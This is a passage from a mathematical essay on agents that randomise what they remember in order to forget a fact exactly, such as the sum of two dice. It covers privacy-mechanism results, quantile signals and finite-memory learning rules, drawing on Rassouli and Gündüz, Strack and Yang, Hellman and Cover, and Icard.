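After a roll of (3,5), the random point is somewhere from 12 to 23. It falls in the piece from 12 to 14 with probability 3/12, the piece from 15 to 19 with probability 5/12, and the piece from 20 to 23 with probability 4/12. Suppose the agent stores the piece from 15 to 19. The pairs that fit this memory, in order of their sums, are (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), (2,4), (2,5), (3,5), (4,5), (4,6), (5,6) and (6,6). Each sum again has one pair, with the same probability as in the list. The entropy of this belief state is 3.274 bits, so the agent has kept 5.170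 − 3.274 = 1.896 bits, the same amount as with the list.

Twelve states with these particular lengths still do not give the memory with the lowest entropy. Li (2020), in *Efficient Approximate Minimum Entropy Coupling of Multiple Probability Distributions*, studies an equivalent problem, in which a device must produce a random number before its user specifies which distribution to sample from. The user then converts the number into a sample from the chosen distribution. Similarly, an agent's memory of the dice must work for any sum. Finding the device with the lowest entropy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that solves every case, but Li gives a fast algorithm that always comes within 2 bits of the minimum.

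Shkel and Yadav (2023), in *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations*, give a lower bound on the entropy of such a memory. It must be at least the uncertainty about the roll that remains after learning the sum that reveals least about it. For the dice that sum is 7, which leaves six equally likely pairs, so the memory needs at least log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. They also prove a sharper bound, but for the dice it gives the same number.

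No memory can have an entropy as low as 2.585 bits. It would need exactly six equally likely states to separate the six ways of making 7, and six equal states cannot be divided into five equal groups for a sum of 8. But a greedy method, which makes each piece as large as every sum allows, does better than the strip. It gives four pieces of 10 sixtieths, two of 5, four of 2 and two of 1, for an entropy of 3.17 bits. These pieces can be sorted into six groups of 10, five groups of 12 or four groups of 15, and joining groups of 10 gives the halves and thirds. Shkel and Yadav cite a proof by Compton that the greedy method's entropy is never more than 1.44 bits above a standard lower bound.

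| Memory | Possible states | Entropy in bits | Bits that come from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 11 pairs | 86,400 | 16.40 | 14.50 |
| Point on the strip | 60 | 5.91 | 4.01 |
| Piece of the strip | 12 | 3.40 | 1.51 |
| Greedy pieces | 12 | 3.17 | 1.28 |

All four memories keep 1.896 bits about the roll and nothing about the sum. The last column is each memory's entropy minus those 1.896 bits. Shkel and Yadav note that a memory with less entropy also takes less randomness to make, which matters because good randomness can be hard to produce.

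### Is it still a rational belief?

The agent that lets a random draw decide what it believes is in the same position as the forecaster who threw away her barometer reading and kept only a label. This comparison is a reply to anyone who objects that an agent shouldn't form beliefs this way.

Its beliefs are what Bayes' theorem gives for someone who knows S and the rule that produced it. Take the agent that stored the piece from 15 to 19. This piece covers 5 of the 60 points, so its overall probability is 5/60 = 1/12. After a roll of (3,5), the probability of storing it is 5/12, so

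P((3,5) | S) = (5/12 × 1/36) ÷ 1/12 = 5/36.

For (4,4), which also adds up to 8, the probability of storing this piece is zero, so the agent can rule that roll out. For (1,1), whose stretch is the whole strip, the probability is 1/12, and the agent's probability for (1,1) stays at 1/36. The agent chose what to store at random, but it forms its beliefs from S by ordinary conditioning, which every agent with the same memory should do in the same way.

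Two agents that saw the same roll can end up disagreeing. If a second agent also rolls (3,5) but stores the piece from 20 to 23, it gives (2,2) a probability of 3/36, while the first agent is certain that (2,2) didn't happen. Neither has made a mistake, because they started with the same evidence but now have different evidence.

Averaging the candidate belief states, instead of picking one at random, works for a weather forecast but fails here, as the two coins show. After (0,0), the agent is equally likely to end up with either column of the first table, and the average of the two columns gives every outcome a probability of 1/4. After (0,1), the only candidate is the column for S = 0, so the average is that column. An agent that held the average would therefore have a uniform belief only when the coins matched. If it noticed that its belief was uniform, it could conclude that the sum was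 not 1. Averaging makes the rule deterministic again, so it reveals the sum in the same way.

With the random draw, the agent keeps less information than if it remembered the roll. An agent that remembers (3,5) gives it a probability of 1, while an agent that has forgotten the sum gives it only 5/36. Exact forgetting requires this loss, but an agent that stored nothing would do worse still, giving (3,5) a probability of 1/36.

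### Where the chance comes from

A second objection is that a physical agent may have no source of true randomness. It doesn't need one here, as long as it has something that is independent of the dice and takes each value with the right probability.

The agent could use the second hand of a clock as a source of randomness, provided the time of the roll is independent of how the dice land. Suppose the agent rolls (3,5) when the second hand is at 41. The pair has 12 points on the strip, and 41 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 5, so the agent counts 5 points on from point 12, reaches point 17, and stores the piece from 15 to 19. If the sum had six pairs, each would have 10 points, and the agent would use the remainder after dividing by 10. Each remainder is equally likely because 60 is a multiple of every number of points a pair can have.

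If the clock counts as part of what the agent observed, the procedure involves no chance, because the same roll at the same second always leads to the same memory. The earlier proof that a deterministic memory must be constant doesn't apply, because a sum of 2 no longer determines the whole observation. The second hand could still be in any of 60 positions. So the agent's belief counts as randomised if X contains only the roll, but not if X also includes the clock.

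But the agent now has a second thing to forget. Suppose it remembers that the second hand was at 41 and that it stored the piece from 15 to 19. It can then check each possible number of pairs. With four pairs, 41 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 15, so the point would have been 11, 26, 41 or 56, and none of these is in the stored piece. One, two, three and six pairs fail in the same way. Only five pairs work, because they allow point 17. The sum must therefore have been 6 or 8, and the roll must have been (2,4) or (3,5). The agent gave those two sums a combined probability of 28% before the roll, and it is now certain that one of them is right.

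The list of 11 pairs has the same weakness. The agent fills all 11 slots at random before it puts in the real roll. If it remembers the original list, it can compare that with the final one and see which slot changed. On 25 of every 36 rolls it finds a change, which reveals both the sum and the roll. On the other 11, the slot already held the real roll by chance, so nothing changed. The agent still learns something from this, because a match is more likely when fewer pairs give the sum. All 11 sums become equally likely. On average the agent recovers 2.2 of the 3.27 bits it was trying to forget.

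With the two coins, the draw decides whether the agent stores the first coin or the opposite of the second. If the agent remembers the draw, it can work out the value of one coin from what it stored, so the two clues about the sum no longer cancel.

A pseudo-random number generator can also supply the draw, but the agent then has to forget the seed as well as the number, or at least be unable to repeat the calculation. Otherwise it can rerun the generator and make the same comparison. An agent that keeps a record of its reasoning would have to leave this calculation out.

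Even an agent that has forgotten the draw is safe only while it learns nothing more about the dice. Suppose the agent with the piece from 15 to 19 later finds out that the red die showed a 3. With no memory of the roll, it would consider the sums from 4 to 9 equally likely. But only one of its 11 remaining pairs, (3,5), has a red 3. The agent can therefore combine the new fact with its old memory to deduce that the sum was 8, although neither would have been enough alone.

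## When a fact can be forgotten and what it costs

The agent with two dice can forget the sum and nothing else because the roll determines the sum. More often, an agent has only evidence about the fact it wants to forget. For example, a teacher marking anonymous essays might want to forget what the handwriting suggests about who wrote them. In 2019, Wentworth saw that the list method didn't cover such cases, and he asked how much information an agent can keep in them and how it should choose what to remember. In their work on privacy, Rassouli and Gündüz had already found a way to calculate both.

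### If the agent knows the fact

The list of 11 pairs is an example of the memory S that the functional representation lemma guarantees for any X and Y with finitely many values. S is independent of Y, and S and Y together determine X. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2023), in *New Privacy Mechanism Design With Direct Access to the Private Data*, use a version that also limits the size of S. If X has n values and Y has k, then S needs at most k(n − 1) + 1 states. For the dice, this limit is 11 × 35 + 1 = 386, far fewer than the 86,400 possible lists. The strip needs only 12 pieces.

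To fill the right slot, an agent generally has to know Y, so if X doesn't determine Y, it needs to see both. The number of bits it then keeps about X follows from an identity that holds for any memory:

I(S;X) = I(S;Y) + H(X|Y) − H(X|S,Y) − I(S;Y|X).

For a memory of the kind the lemma guarantees, the first and third terms on the right are zero, so the agent keeps H(X|Y) − I(S;Y|X) bits. Here I(S;Y|X) is the information S would provide about Y to someone who already knew X. If X determines Y, this term is zero and the agent keeps the full H(X|Y), which is 1.896 bits for the dice, but otherwise it may keep less.

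Wentworth mistakenly thought that an agent who sees both X and Y can always keep H(X|Y) bits about X while forgetting Y. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz) studies a recommender who knows whether a job applicant is qualified and wants to tell an employer without revealing anything about the applicant's age. An interviewer who wants to forget applicants' ages has the same problem. Suppose half of all applicants are over 40, and three quarters of the older applicants are qualified but only a quarter of the younger ones. If the interviewer knows an applicant's age group (Y), there are H(X|Y) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty left about whether the applicant is qualified (X).

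The interviewer could use the list method, with one slot for each age group. Both slots hold "qualified" 3/16 of the time and both hold "unqualified" 3/16 of the time, and in those cases the interviewer still knows whether the applicant is qualified. The rest of the time the slots differ, and the interviewer considers both answers equally likely. So the list keeps only 6/16 = 0.375 bits about qualification. It keeps 0.81 bits about qualification and age taken together, but some of that information doesn't help with hiring. For example, if the over-40s slot holds "qualified" and the other holds "unqualified", the interviewer learns that the applicant fits the general pattern, but not whether they are over 40 and qualified or younger and unqualified.

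The best memory keeps 0.5 bits. If an applicant goes against the pattern, the interviewer always records whether they are qualified. If an applicant fits the pattern, the interviewer records this with probability 1/3 and otherwise writes nothing. Half of the applicants recorded as qualified, half of those recorded as unqualified and half of those left blank are then over 40. He et al. prove that when X has only two values, the agent always falls short of Wentworth's figure, unless X and Y are independent or one determines the other.

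### If the agent has only clues

If the interviewer never learns the applicant's age, knowing that the applicant is qualified still raises the probability that they are over 40 from 1/2 to 3/4. But the interviewer can no longer treat applicants who go against this pattern differently from others, so the only memory that works is a blank one.

Rassouli and Gündüz give a test for when an agent that sees only X can keep something. Each possible observation x has a row listing the probability of every value of Y given x. The agent can keep something exactly when these rows are linearly dependent, which means that some combination of them, with multipliers not all zero, sums to zero.

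To see why, suppose the agent has a memory s that reveals nothing about Y. Its beliefs about X may have changed, but its beliefs about Y are the same as before:

Σ P(x|s) P(y|x) = Σ P(x) P(y|x) for every y.

If P(x|s) differs from P(x), the differences P(x|s) − P(x) are multipliers that make the rows cancel. Conversely, given any such multipliers v(x), the agent can use two belief states, P(x) + αv(x) and P(x) − αv(x), with α small enough to keep every probability above zero. These average to the prior for X, and both leave Y at its prior. If the agent chooses between them with the right odds after each observation, so that it enters each half the time overall, it keeps some information about X and none about Y.

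Readers of Wentworth's post gave two examples in which an agent that sees only X can't forget Y while keeping everything else. The test shows that in both examples, the agent can't keep anything if it forgets Y.

In one example, the agent sees the first of two fair coins and wants to forget their sum, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The sums 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) if the first coin lands tails and (0, 1/2, 1/2) if it lands heads. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so they are linearly independent, and the agent can forget the sum only by forgetting the coin too. A direct calculation gives the same result. If the agent's memory leaves it with a probability p that the first coin was heads, it gives a sum of 2 the probability p/2. This has to equal the prior of 1/4, so p must be 1/2.

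In the other, X and Y are different numbers from 1 to 3, and all six combinations are equally likely, as when the agent draws one of three numbered cards and a friend draws another. The agent wants to forget what its own card reveals about the friend's. If the agent's memory gives its own card a probability p of being the 1, then the friend has the 1 with probability (1 − p)/2. This must be 1/3 if the memory is to reveal nothing about the friend's card, so p is also 1/3, and the same goes for the 2 and the 3. The agent therefore can't keep any information about its own card, whereas by Wentworth's figure it could have kept one bit.

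The agent can, surprisingly, keep more information about its own card if it looks at the friend's card first. Knowing both cards, it can use the list method, with one slot for each card the friend might have. It can arrange the lists so that two of the three slots always hold the same number, which it then believes with probability 2/3. This keeps 0.67 bits of information about its own card and still reveals nothing about the friend's. With the coins, an agent that also sees the sum can keep 0.19 bits about the first coin.

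The difference is greater still for quantities that follow a joint bell curve. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that an agent that sees only X can then keep nothing about X, however weak its correlation with Y. Any difference in the agent's beliefs about X produces a blurred difference in its beliefs about Y, and a bell-shaped blur never removes a difference completely. An agent that sees both can subtract from X the part that Y predicts and store the rest, which keeps 1 bit about X if the correlation is 0.5 and 3.3 bits if it is 0.1.

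For quantities with finitely many values, a more detailed observation helps. If X has more possible values than Y, there are more rows than entries in each row, so the rows must be linearly dependent. There are many more possible essays than pupils in a class, so the teacher can always keep some information.

### Finding the best memory

The test only shows whether an agent can keep anything. To find the most it can keep, Rassouli and Gündüz use a linear programme, which makes a weighted sum as small or as large as possible while satisfying a set of linear equations. In their worked example, X has four possible values, A, B, C and D, and Y is a yes/no fact.

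| Observation | Probability | Chance that Y is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| D | 1/8 | 0.4 |

X has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and the prior probability of "yes" is 0.4625.

In the first phase, we find the belief states the agent may use, which are those that give "yes" a probability of exactly 0.4625. We only need to consider states with two possible letters, because the agent can split any permitted state with more letters into permitted states with fewer, and it knows more on average after the split. One of the two letters must make "yes" less likely than 0.4625 (A or D) and the other more likely (B or C). That leaves four pairs, and the required probability of "yes" determines the probabilities of the two letters in each pair. For example, A and B must have probabilities 0.675 and 0.325, because 0.675 × 0.3 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.4625.

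In the second phase, we decide how often the agent should enter each of the four states. Weighted by these frequencies, the states must average to the prior for X, and their average entropy should be as low as possible because it measures what the agent will no longer know about the letter.

| Possible letters | Probabilities | Entropy in bits | How often the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.910 | 69.8% |
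| A or C | 0.188, 0.812 | 0.696 | 15.4% |
| B or D | 0.156, 0.844 | 0.625 | 14.8% |
| C or D | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.954 | never |

The average entropy is 0.835 bits, so the agent keeps 1.75 − 0.835 = 0.915 bits. (Rassouli and Gündüz print 0.9063, but the weights and entropies they list give 0.9153.)

In the solution, the agent should always enter the state "A or C" after observing C, and "B or D" after observing D. It should randomise only after A and B. After A, it enters "A or B" 94% of the time and "A or C" otherwise. After B, it enters "A or B" 91% of the time and "B or D" otherwise.

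The letter carried only 0.13 bits about Y, but the agent has to give up 0.83 bits to forget them. In the dice example, the agent gave up 3.27 bits to forget a sum that carried 3.27 bits, so it lost nothing extra.

The method also shows that an agent never needs more memory states than there are possible observations. Here it needs three memory states for four letters. Each belief state needs at most as many possibilities as Y has values. For the dice, that is at most 11 pairs, one for each sum, and the list and the strip both gave 11.

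### Wentworth's guess

After readers convinced Wentworth that the agent can't always keep H(X|Y) bits, he guessed that, in general, it should throw away all information about the distribution P(Y|X) and keep the rest. His reason was that P(Y|X) is the smallest summary of everything X reveals about Y, according to his earlier theorem on minimal maps.

Discarding all information about P(Y|X) removes everything about Y, but it usually removes too much. In the example with four letters, the chances of "yes" are 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, all different, so anyone who knows P(Y|X) knows the letter. An agent that discards all of this information therefore keeps nothing about the letter, although it could have kept 0.915 bits and still removed everything about Y.

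In a simpler example of the problem, the agent sees only the number of heads from two fair coins and wants to forget the first coin. The probability that the first coin was heads is 0 if there were no heads, 1/2 if there was one and 1 if there were two. Because these probabilities all differ, the agent again keeps nothing under Wentworth's rule. But it can safely remember whether the two coins matched, because the first coin is equally likely to be heads either way. The agent then keeps 1 of the 1.5 bits in the number of heads and loses only the half bit about the first coin.

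If the coins matched, the agent had conclusive evidence about the first coin, and if they differed, it had none. So the agent remembers how strong its evidence was but not which result it supported. Wentworth's rule discards the strength of the evidence because it is information about P(Y|X), but it reveals nothing about Y.

Rassouli and Gündüz prove that a memory of the kind Wentworth proposed is optimal exactly when the distinct rows P(Y|x) are linearly independent. The distinct rows are always independent if X determines Y, because each then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Wentworth's rule is therefore right for the dice, where it keeps the full 1.896 bits.

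### Forgetting without chance

The agent that remembers whether the two coins matched doesn't need to randomise. Nor does an agent that has rolled two dice and wants to forget only whether the sum is even. It can remember the number on the red die and whether the blue die is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}. Each pair has one odd and one even number, so the sum is equally likely to be odd or even. The memory has 6 × 3 = 18 equally likely states, which is log₂ 18, or about 4.17 bits. No memory can keep more information about the roll, because the roll has about 5.17 bits and the agent has to lose one.

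A deterministic rule sorts the possible observations into groups, and the agent stores only which group its observation belongs to. The agent forgets Y if and only if Y has its prior distribution within every group. If Y is the sum of two dice, this happens only when a single group contains every roll.

When X determines Y, a deterministic rule must meet a stricter condition to do as well as any random one. The agent must be able to arrange the observations in a table, with one row for each value of Y and one column for each memory state, so that each cell holds one observation whose probability is the probability of its row times that of its column. If all observations are equally likely, this is possible only when every value of Y can arise in the same number of ways. With two dice, this holds if Y is whether the sum is odd or even, since each arises in 18 ways, but not if Y is the sum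 itself, which can arise in one to six ways depending on its value.

Some facts lie between these extremes. Suppose the agent wants to forget whether it rolled a double. It can keep the red die, because whatever the red die shows, the blue one matches it one time in six. A deterministic rule sorts the possible rolls into groups, and the agent remembers only which group its roll was in. Each group must contain at least one of the six doubles, so there are at most six groups, and no deterministic rule can keep more information than the red die gives. A randomised rule can keep nearly 2 bits more.

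| Fact to forget | Most bits kept without chance | Most bits kept with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sum is even | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Whether the roll is a double | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| The sum | 0 | 1.90 |

Randomness can also become unnecessary if the agent measures more finely. Suppose a doctor knows a child's height and age and wants to forget the age. The doctor can store the child's percentile, the percentage of children of the same age who are shorter. A child of any age is as likely to be in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth, so the percentile carries no information about age. But someone who knows both the percentile and the age can work out the height. Strack and Yang (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Signals*, call this the quantile signal, and it needs no randomness as long as height varies continuously.

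If the doctor measures only to the nearest centimetre, many children of the same age share a recorded height, and each recorded height covers a range of percentiles. To keep the percentile independent of age, the doctor has to pick a point in that range at random. Measuring the millimetres too would have made the random draw unnecessary, just as the second hand of a clock replaced the dice in the previous section.

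### What the memory is for

The strip of 60 points is also a quantile signal, because the stored point gives the roll's position, in order of the red die, among the pairs with the same sum. Strack and Yang show that every memory that reveals nothing about Y is either a reordering of this signal or a less informative version of such a reordering. To reorder the signal, an agent can shuffle the points on the strip differently for each value of Y, as long as their overall distribution stays uniform. No reordered signal is better than another for some purposes without being worse for others.

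Strack and Yang also show that choosing a reordering is equivalent to choosing how the slots of a list depend on one another. In cousin_it's list, the agent fills each slot independently. On the strip, a high point gives a high red die in every slot. Both memories keep 1.896 bits about the roll, but if the agent later has to estimate the red die, its mean squared error is 2.92 with no memory, 2.72 with the list and 1.72 with the strip. Strack and Yang prove that no memory independent of the sum can achieve a lower error than the strip.

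The best thing to remember can depend on the task. One of the paper's examples is equivalent to tossing two coins. The agent sees both coins, wants to forget the first, and cares about the number of heads. It could remember the second coin, which is the quantile signal here, or whether the two coins matched.

| Memory | Bits kept about the number of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
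| The second coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Whether the coins matched | 1 | 0.50 |

Remembering whether the two coins matched keeps twice as many bits about the number of heads as remembering one coin, and half the time the agent knows there was exactly one head. But its best estimate of the number of heads is 1 whether they matched or not, so its squared error is as high as if it remembered nothing. An agent that must choose what to remember before it knows its task can't have both the extra information and the lower error.

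The best strategy in the four-letter example also changes if the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 4 and the agent wants a low squared error. Rassouli and Gündüz find that the agent should use the same belief states in different proportions, with "C or D" 20% of the time and "A or C" never. This lowers its average squared error from 0.33 to 0.24, but it keeps 0.85 bits of information instead of 0.92.

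He and colleagues found an exception. If X has only two values and the agent also sees Y, one memory is best for every task. The interviewer's rule is an example, so it doesn't matter whether the interviewer later has to hire, set a salary or bet on the applicant's performance. With three or more values, the best memory can depend on the task.

### Allowing a small leak

All these results require the agent to forget Y completely. If it may keep a trace of Y, it needs much less randomness.

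Suppose the dice agent remembers only whether the red die was higher than the blue one, counting a tie as "not higher". This deterministic rule keeps 0.980 bits about the roll and leaks only 0.057 of the 3.274 bits about the sum. If the agent had to forget the sum exactly, a deterministic rule could keep no information about the roll.

Allowing the same leak helps an agent that can randomise very little. When X determines Y, the identity from earlier in this section implies that the agent can keep at most one more bit for each bit it may leak, so a leak of 0.057 bits raises the limit from 1.896 to 1.953 bits. In the method Zamani and colleagues give for using this allowance, the agent keeps a record that reveals nothing about the sum, but with a small probability, here 1.7%, it also writes the sum down.

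Each leaked bit can let the agent keep more if the agent has only clues about Y. An agent that sees the first of two coins can't keep anything if it must forget the sum exactly, but it can keep 2 bits about the coin for every bit it leaks about the sum. Rassouli and Gündüz give a more extreme example, in which an observation of 1.49 bits carries only 0.054 bits about Y. Exact forgetting leaves the agent with 0.51 bits, and almost all of that loss comes from requiring the forgetting to be exact. The first tiny leak lets the agent keep at least 43 times as much extra information as it leaks.

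In *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, Xu and Zhao (2025) describe all the best memories for an agent that may reveal only a limited amount about Y. The agent builds its memory in two steps. First it records the information about Y that it is allowed to keep, and as little else as possible. Then it adds a second record that reveals nothing more about Y to someone who has read the first. Any unnecessary detail in the first record would restrict what the second can contain, because the agent can't remove it later.

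The method also covers limits that apply to each belief state and not just to the average. Recording whether red was higher leaks only 0.057 bits about the sum on average, but an agent that remembers "red was higher" can be certain that the sum wasn't 2 or 12, since both are ties. Suppose instead that no sum's probability may fall below half its prior or rise above twice its prior. Every memory state must then allow for a sum of 2, which only (1,1) can produce, so a deterministic rule again keeps nothing. To remember which die was higher within this limit, the agent has to record some ties as "red was higher" at random. If it does so for 23% of ties, it keeps 0.87 bits.

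## Agents with little memory or no knowledge of their position

An agent that forgets the sum of two dice chooses what to forget. Other agents lose information without choosing to, because evidence keeps arriving and their memory is too small for it, or because they can't tell which of several similar situations they are in. Randomising can help these agents too, although they don't need to forget any particular fact exactly. The agent that used one switch to record a lamp's colour gained nothing from a coin, but it filled its memory only once. A coin can help when an agent updates the same small memory repeatedly.

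### A coin and three memory states

Suppose an agent watches one coin being tossed endlessly. The coin is either a heads coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6, or a tails coin, which lands heads with probability 0.4. The two are equally likely, and after every toss the agent guesses which coin it is. If it could count the tosses and the heads, it would eventually almost never be wrong. But it has only three memory states, called low, middle and high. Its next state can depend only on its present state and the latest toss, and it follows the same rule every time.

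The obvious rule is a counter. The agent moves up a state after heads and down a state after tails, unless it is already at that end. It guesses "heads coin" in the upper states and "tails coin" in the lower ones. In the middle state, the two guesses are equally good.

To find how often the counter is wrong, suppose it is watching the heads coin. In the long run, the agent must move from low to middle as often as it moves from middle to low, so

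0.6 × P(low) = 0.4 × P(middle),

which makes the middle state 1.5 times as likely as the low one. In the same way, the high state is 1.5 times as likely as the middle one. The agent therefore spends its time in the low, middle and high states in the proportions 4 : 6 : 9. It is wrong whenever it is low and half the time when it is in the middle, which comes to (4 + 3)/19, or 36.8%. The tails coin gives the same figure by symmetry. An agent that guessed from the latest toss alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so the third state hasn't helped much.

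### Leaving the ends at random

The counter loses accuracy in the middle state, where it spends 32% of its time and the agent is 50% confident that it has the heads coin, as it was before the first toss. In the high state the agent should be 69% (9/13) confident, because it is in that state 9/19 of the time with the heads coin and 4/19 of the time with the tails coin. In the low state its confidence should be 31%.

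Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found that the agent can avoid the middle state by using chance. When the agent is high and sees tails, it moves down only with a small probability δ, and otherwise ignores the toss. When it is low and sees heads, it moves up with the same probability. For the heads coin, the moves now balance when

0.6δ × P(low) = 0.4 × P(middle) and 0.6 × P(middle) = 0.4δ × P(high).

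The proportions become 4 : 6δ : 9, and the agent is wrong with probability (4 + 3δ)/(13 + 6δ).

| Chance of leaving an end after a contrary toss (δ) | Time in the middle state | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain counter) | 31.6% | 36.8% |
| 1/2 | 18.8% | 34.4% |
| 1/10 | 4.4% | 31.6% |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 30.9% |
| 0 (never leaves) | 0% | 40% |

As δ shrinks, the error approaches 4/13, or 30.8%, without reaching it. At δ = 0 the agent moves to one end after the first toss and stays there, so it is wrong as often as a single toss is misleading. No value of δ is therefore best, because any positive value can be improved on by a smaller one. Hellman and Cover showed that in general no optimal rule exists, and that the rules that come arbitrarily close to the limit use randomness.

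A small δ also makes the agent slow to correct a mistake. With δ = 1/100, an agent that has wrongly settled on the tails coin takes about 280 tosses on average to change its mind. After 100 tosses it is still wrong about 36% of the time, which is hardly better than the counter.

This agent has randomised beliefs. If it is in the high state and sees tails, chance decides whether it stays 69% confident in the heads coin or drops to 50%. The agent randomises its move between belief states, but it has no reason to randomise its guess as well. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) points out that the usual argument against randomising still applies to the guess.

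### Why three states can't do better

Hellman and Cover also proved that no rule with three states, random or otherwise, can get below 30.8%. For two equally likely hypotheses and m memory states, the limit is

1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1),

where γ measures how much two opposite observations can differ as evidence. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the heads coin as with the tails coin, and tails is 1/1.5 times as likely, so γ = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. With m = 3 the limit is 1/(2.25 + 1) = 4/13.

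For each state, the proof divides how often the agent is there with the heads coin by how often it is there with the tails coin, then orders the states by this ratio. With either coin, moves up and down the order must balance. The tosses that send the agent up are at most 1.5 times as likely with the heads coin as with the tails coin, and the tosses that bring it back are at most 1.5 times as likely with the tails coin as with the heads coin, so the ratio can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 from one state to the next. Among three states, the highest ratio is therefore at most 2.25² ≈ 5.06 times the lowest. If the agent is wrong with probability e whichever coin it has, ((1 − e)/e)² can't exceed 5.06, so e is at least 4/13.

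The general version of the formula allows for unequal priors. It implies that if one coin is more than about 5.06 times as likely as the other before any tosses, an agent with three memory states can't do better than to ignore the tosses and always guess the likelier coin.

### Chance in place of a clock

The argument that some deterministic rule does as well as any mixture doesn't apply here, because the agent uses its rule more than once. Berg and colleagues explain that one could replace all the agent's random draws with the fixed sequence that works best, but a rule that follows this sequence would treat the thousandth toss differently from the tenth. The agent would then have to count the tosses, which takes up memory.

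If its clock doesn't count towards its memory, an agent needs only a tiny memory to bring the error down to zero. In 1969 Cover described a method with four states, which combine two possible guesses with a yes/no record of whether the current run is unbroken. The agent alternates between looking for a run of heads and looking for a run of tails, and it changes its guess only if it sees the complete run. The required runs get longer over time. In our example, the i-th test for heads could require a run that the heads coin produces with probability about 1/i. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the heads coin passes the test infinitely often. The tails coin produces the same run with probability about 1/i^1.8. These probabilities add up to a finite number, so the tails coin passes only finitely many times. The tests for tails work the same way with the coins swapped, so after some point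 the agent's guess is always right. Koplowitz later showed that three states are enough.

Without a clock, the agent cannot know how long a run to look for, but it can still use chance, through δ, to make something happen about once every hundred tosses.

In this case, the agent can't substitute a pseudo-random generator, because keeping track of the generator's place in its sequence takes memory that the agent doesn't have. It could instead use the second hand of a wall clock, whose position is stored outside the agent's memory, provided the tosses come at irregular times. If the agent leaves an end only when the hand points to 0, then δ is 1/60 and the long-run error is 30.9%.

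The agent could also add a fourth state. A plain counter with four states spends its time in them in the proportions 8 : 12 : 18 : 27, so it is wrong 20/65, or 4/13, of the time. This is exactly the limit for three states with randomness, so in this example randomness helps as much as one extra state.

### Two random states against any number

Randomisation helps far more in other problems. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of memory states m and any δ > 0, however small, there is a problem in which every deterministic rule with m states is wrong at least ½ − δ of the time, while the best random rule with two states is wrong at most δ of the time. The problem is chosen after m, so the theorem doesn't provide a single problem on which deterministic rules of every size do this badly.

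In the hard problems, the informative event is rare. Suppose a coin lands tails either once in ten thousand tosses or once in a hundred million. An agent with one on/off switch can turn it on whenever it sees tails, and turn it off after each heads with probability one in a million. If tails come once in ten thousand tosses, the switch turns on about a hundred times faster than it turns off, so it is on 99% of the time. With the rarer tails, it is off 99% of the time. An agent that guesses from the switch is therefore wrong about 1% of the time with either coin.

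A small deterministic memory can't do this. The agent sees thousands of heads in a row between one tails and the next. A memory with m states must return to an earlier state after at most m heads, and it then cycles through the same states until the next tails. The agent can't distinguish a gap of ten thousand tosses from one of a hundred million, because its memory starts repeating long before either ends. A deterministic agent could match the random one by counting the heads since the last tails, up to 40,000, and guessing that tails are frequent until it reaches that number. It would need about 40,000 states, or 16 switches instead of one.

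Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for each problem a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory already is. This is compatible with the 1971 theorem because the number can be arbitrarily large for some choices of problem. For the coins with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it is less than one bit, because a plain counter with 2(m − 1) states does as well as any random rule with m. An agent with a large memory therefore loses only a small fraction of it by doing without randomness. Extra memory doesn't help an agent that has to forget the sum of two dice, because a deterministic rule can't keep any information however much memory it has.

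### Icard's case for randomness

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, uses results like these to defend randomising in general. He accepts the Bayesian argument that randomising can't improve a single decision, and looks for assumptions behind it that real agents violate. One is that the agent has had time to work out the best option. An agent that hasn't should use a coin if the best option it has found so far involves one. He calls this reason banal. Limited memory is the more interesting reason, because it applies even to an agent that can work out the best strategy without effort but has little memory for carrying it out.

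His main example is an agent with two states that guesses whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.99 or 0.9. A deterministic agent can guess 0.99 until it sees the first tails and 0.9 from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and barely more than half the time after 500, because by then even the 0.99 coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once. In the long run, an agent does slightly better by guessing 0.99 after heads and 0.9 after tails. This is right 54.5% of the time, and no deterministic rule with two states beats it. If the agent still switches to 0.9 after tails, but returns to 0.99 with a probability of about 0.03 after each heads, it is right 77% of the time.

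Icard connects this with Harold Kuhn's theorem in game theory. If there are only finitely many possible inputs and there is no penalty for computation, a program that tosses coins as it runs behaves like a lottery over deterministic programs, with one draw at the start. Some program in the lottery must then do at least as well as the original. But if every program is limited to two states, this argument can fail, because the lottery may have to include programs with more states than that. A lottery over only those rules that are right at most 54.5% of the time cannot be right 77% of the time.

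The same thing can happen when the agent has nothing to learn. In another of his examples, a driver meets 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each time she skips one, she has a one in ten chance of a fine of 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car, so each stop adds more wear than the one before. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, in any order, at an expected cost of 27.1. This plan requires her to remember how many signs she has skipped. If she can't, her only options without randomising are to stop every time, which costs 28.1, or never, which has an expected cost of 71. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the expected cost to 27.4, which recovers most of the loss from forgetting.

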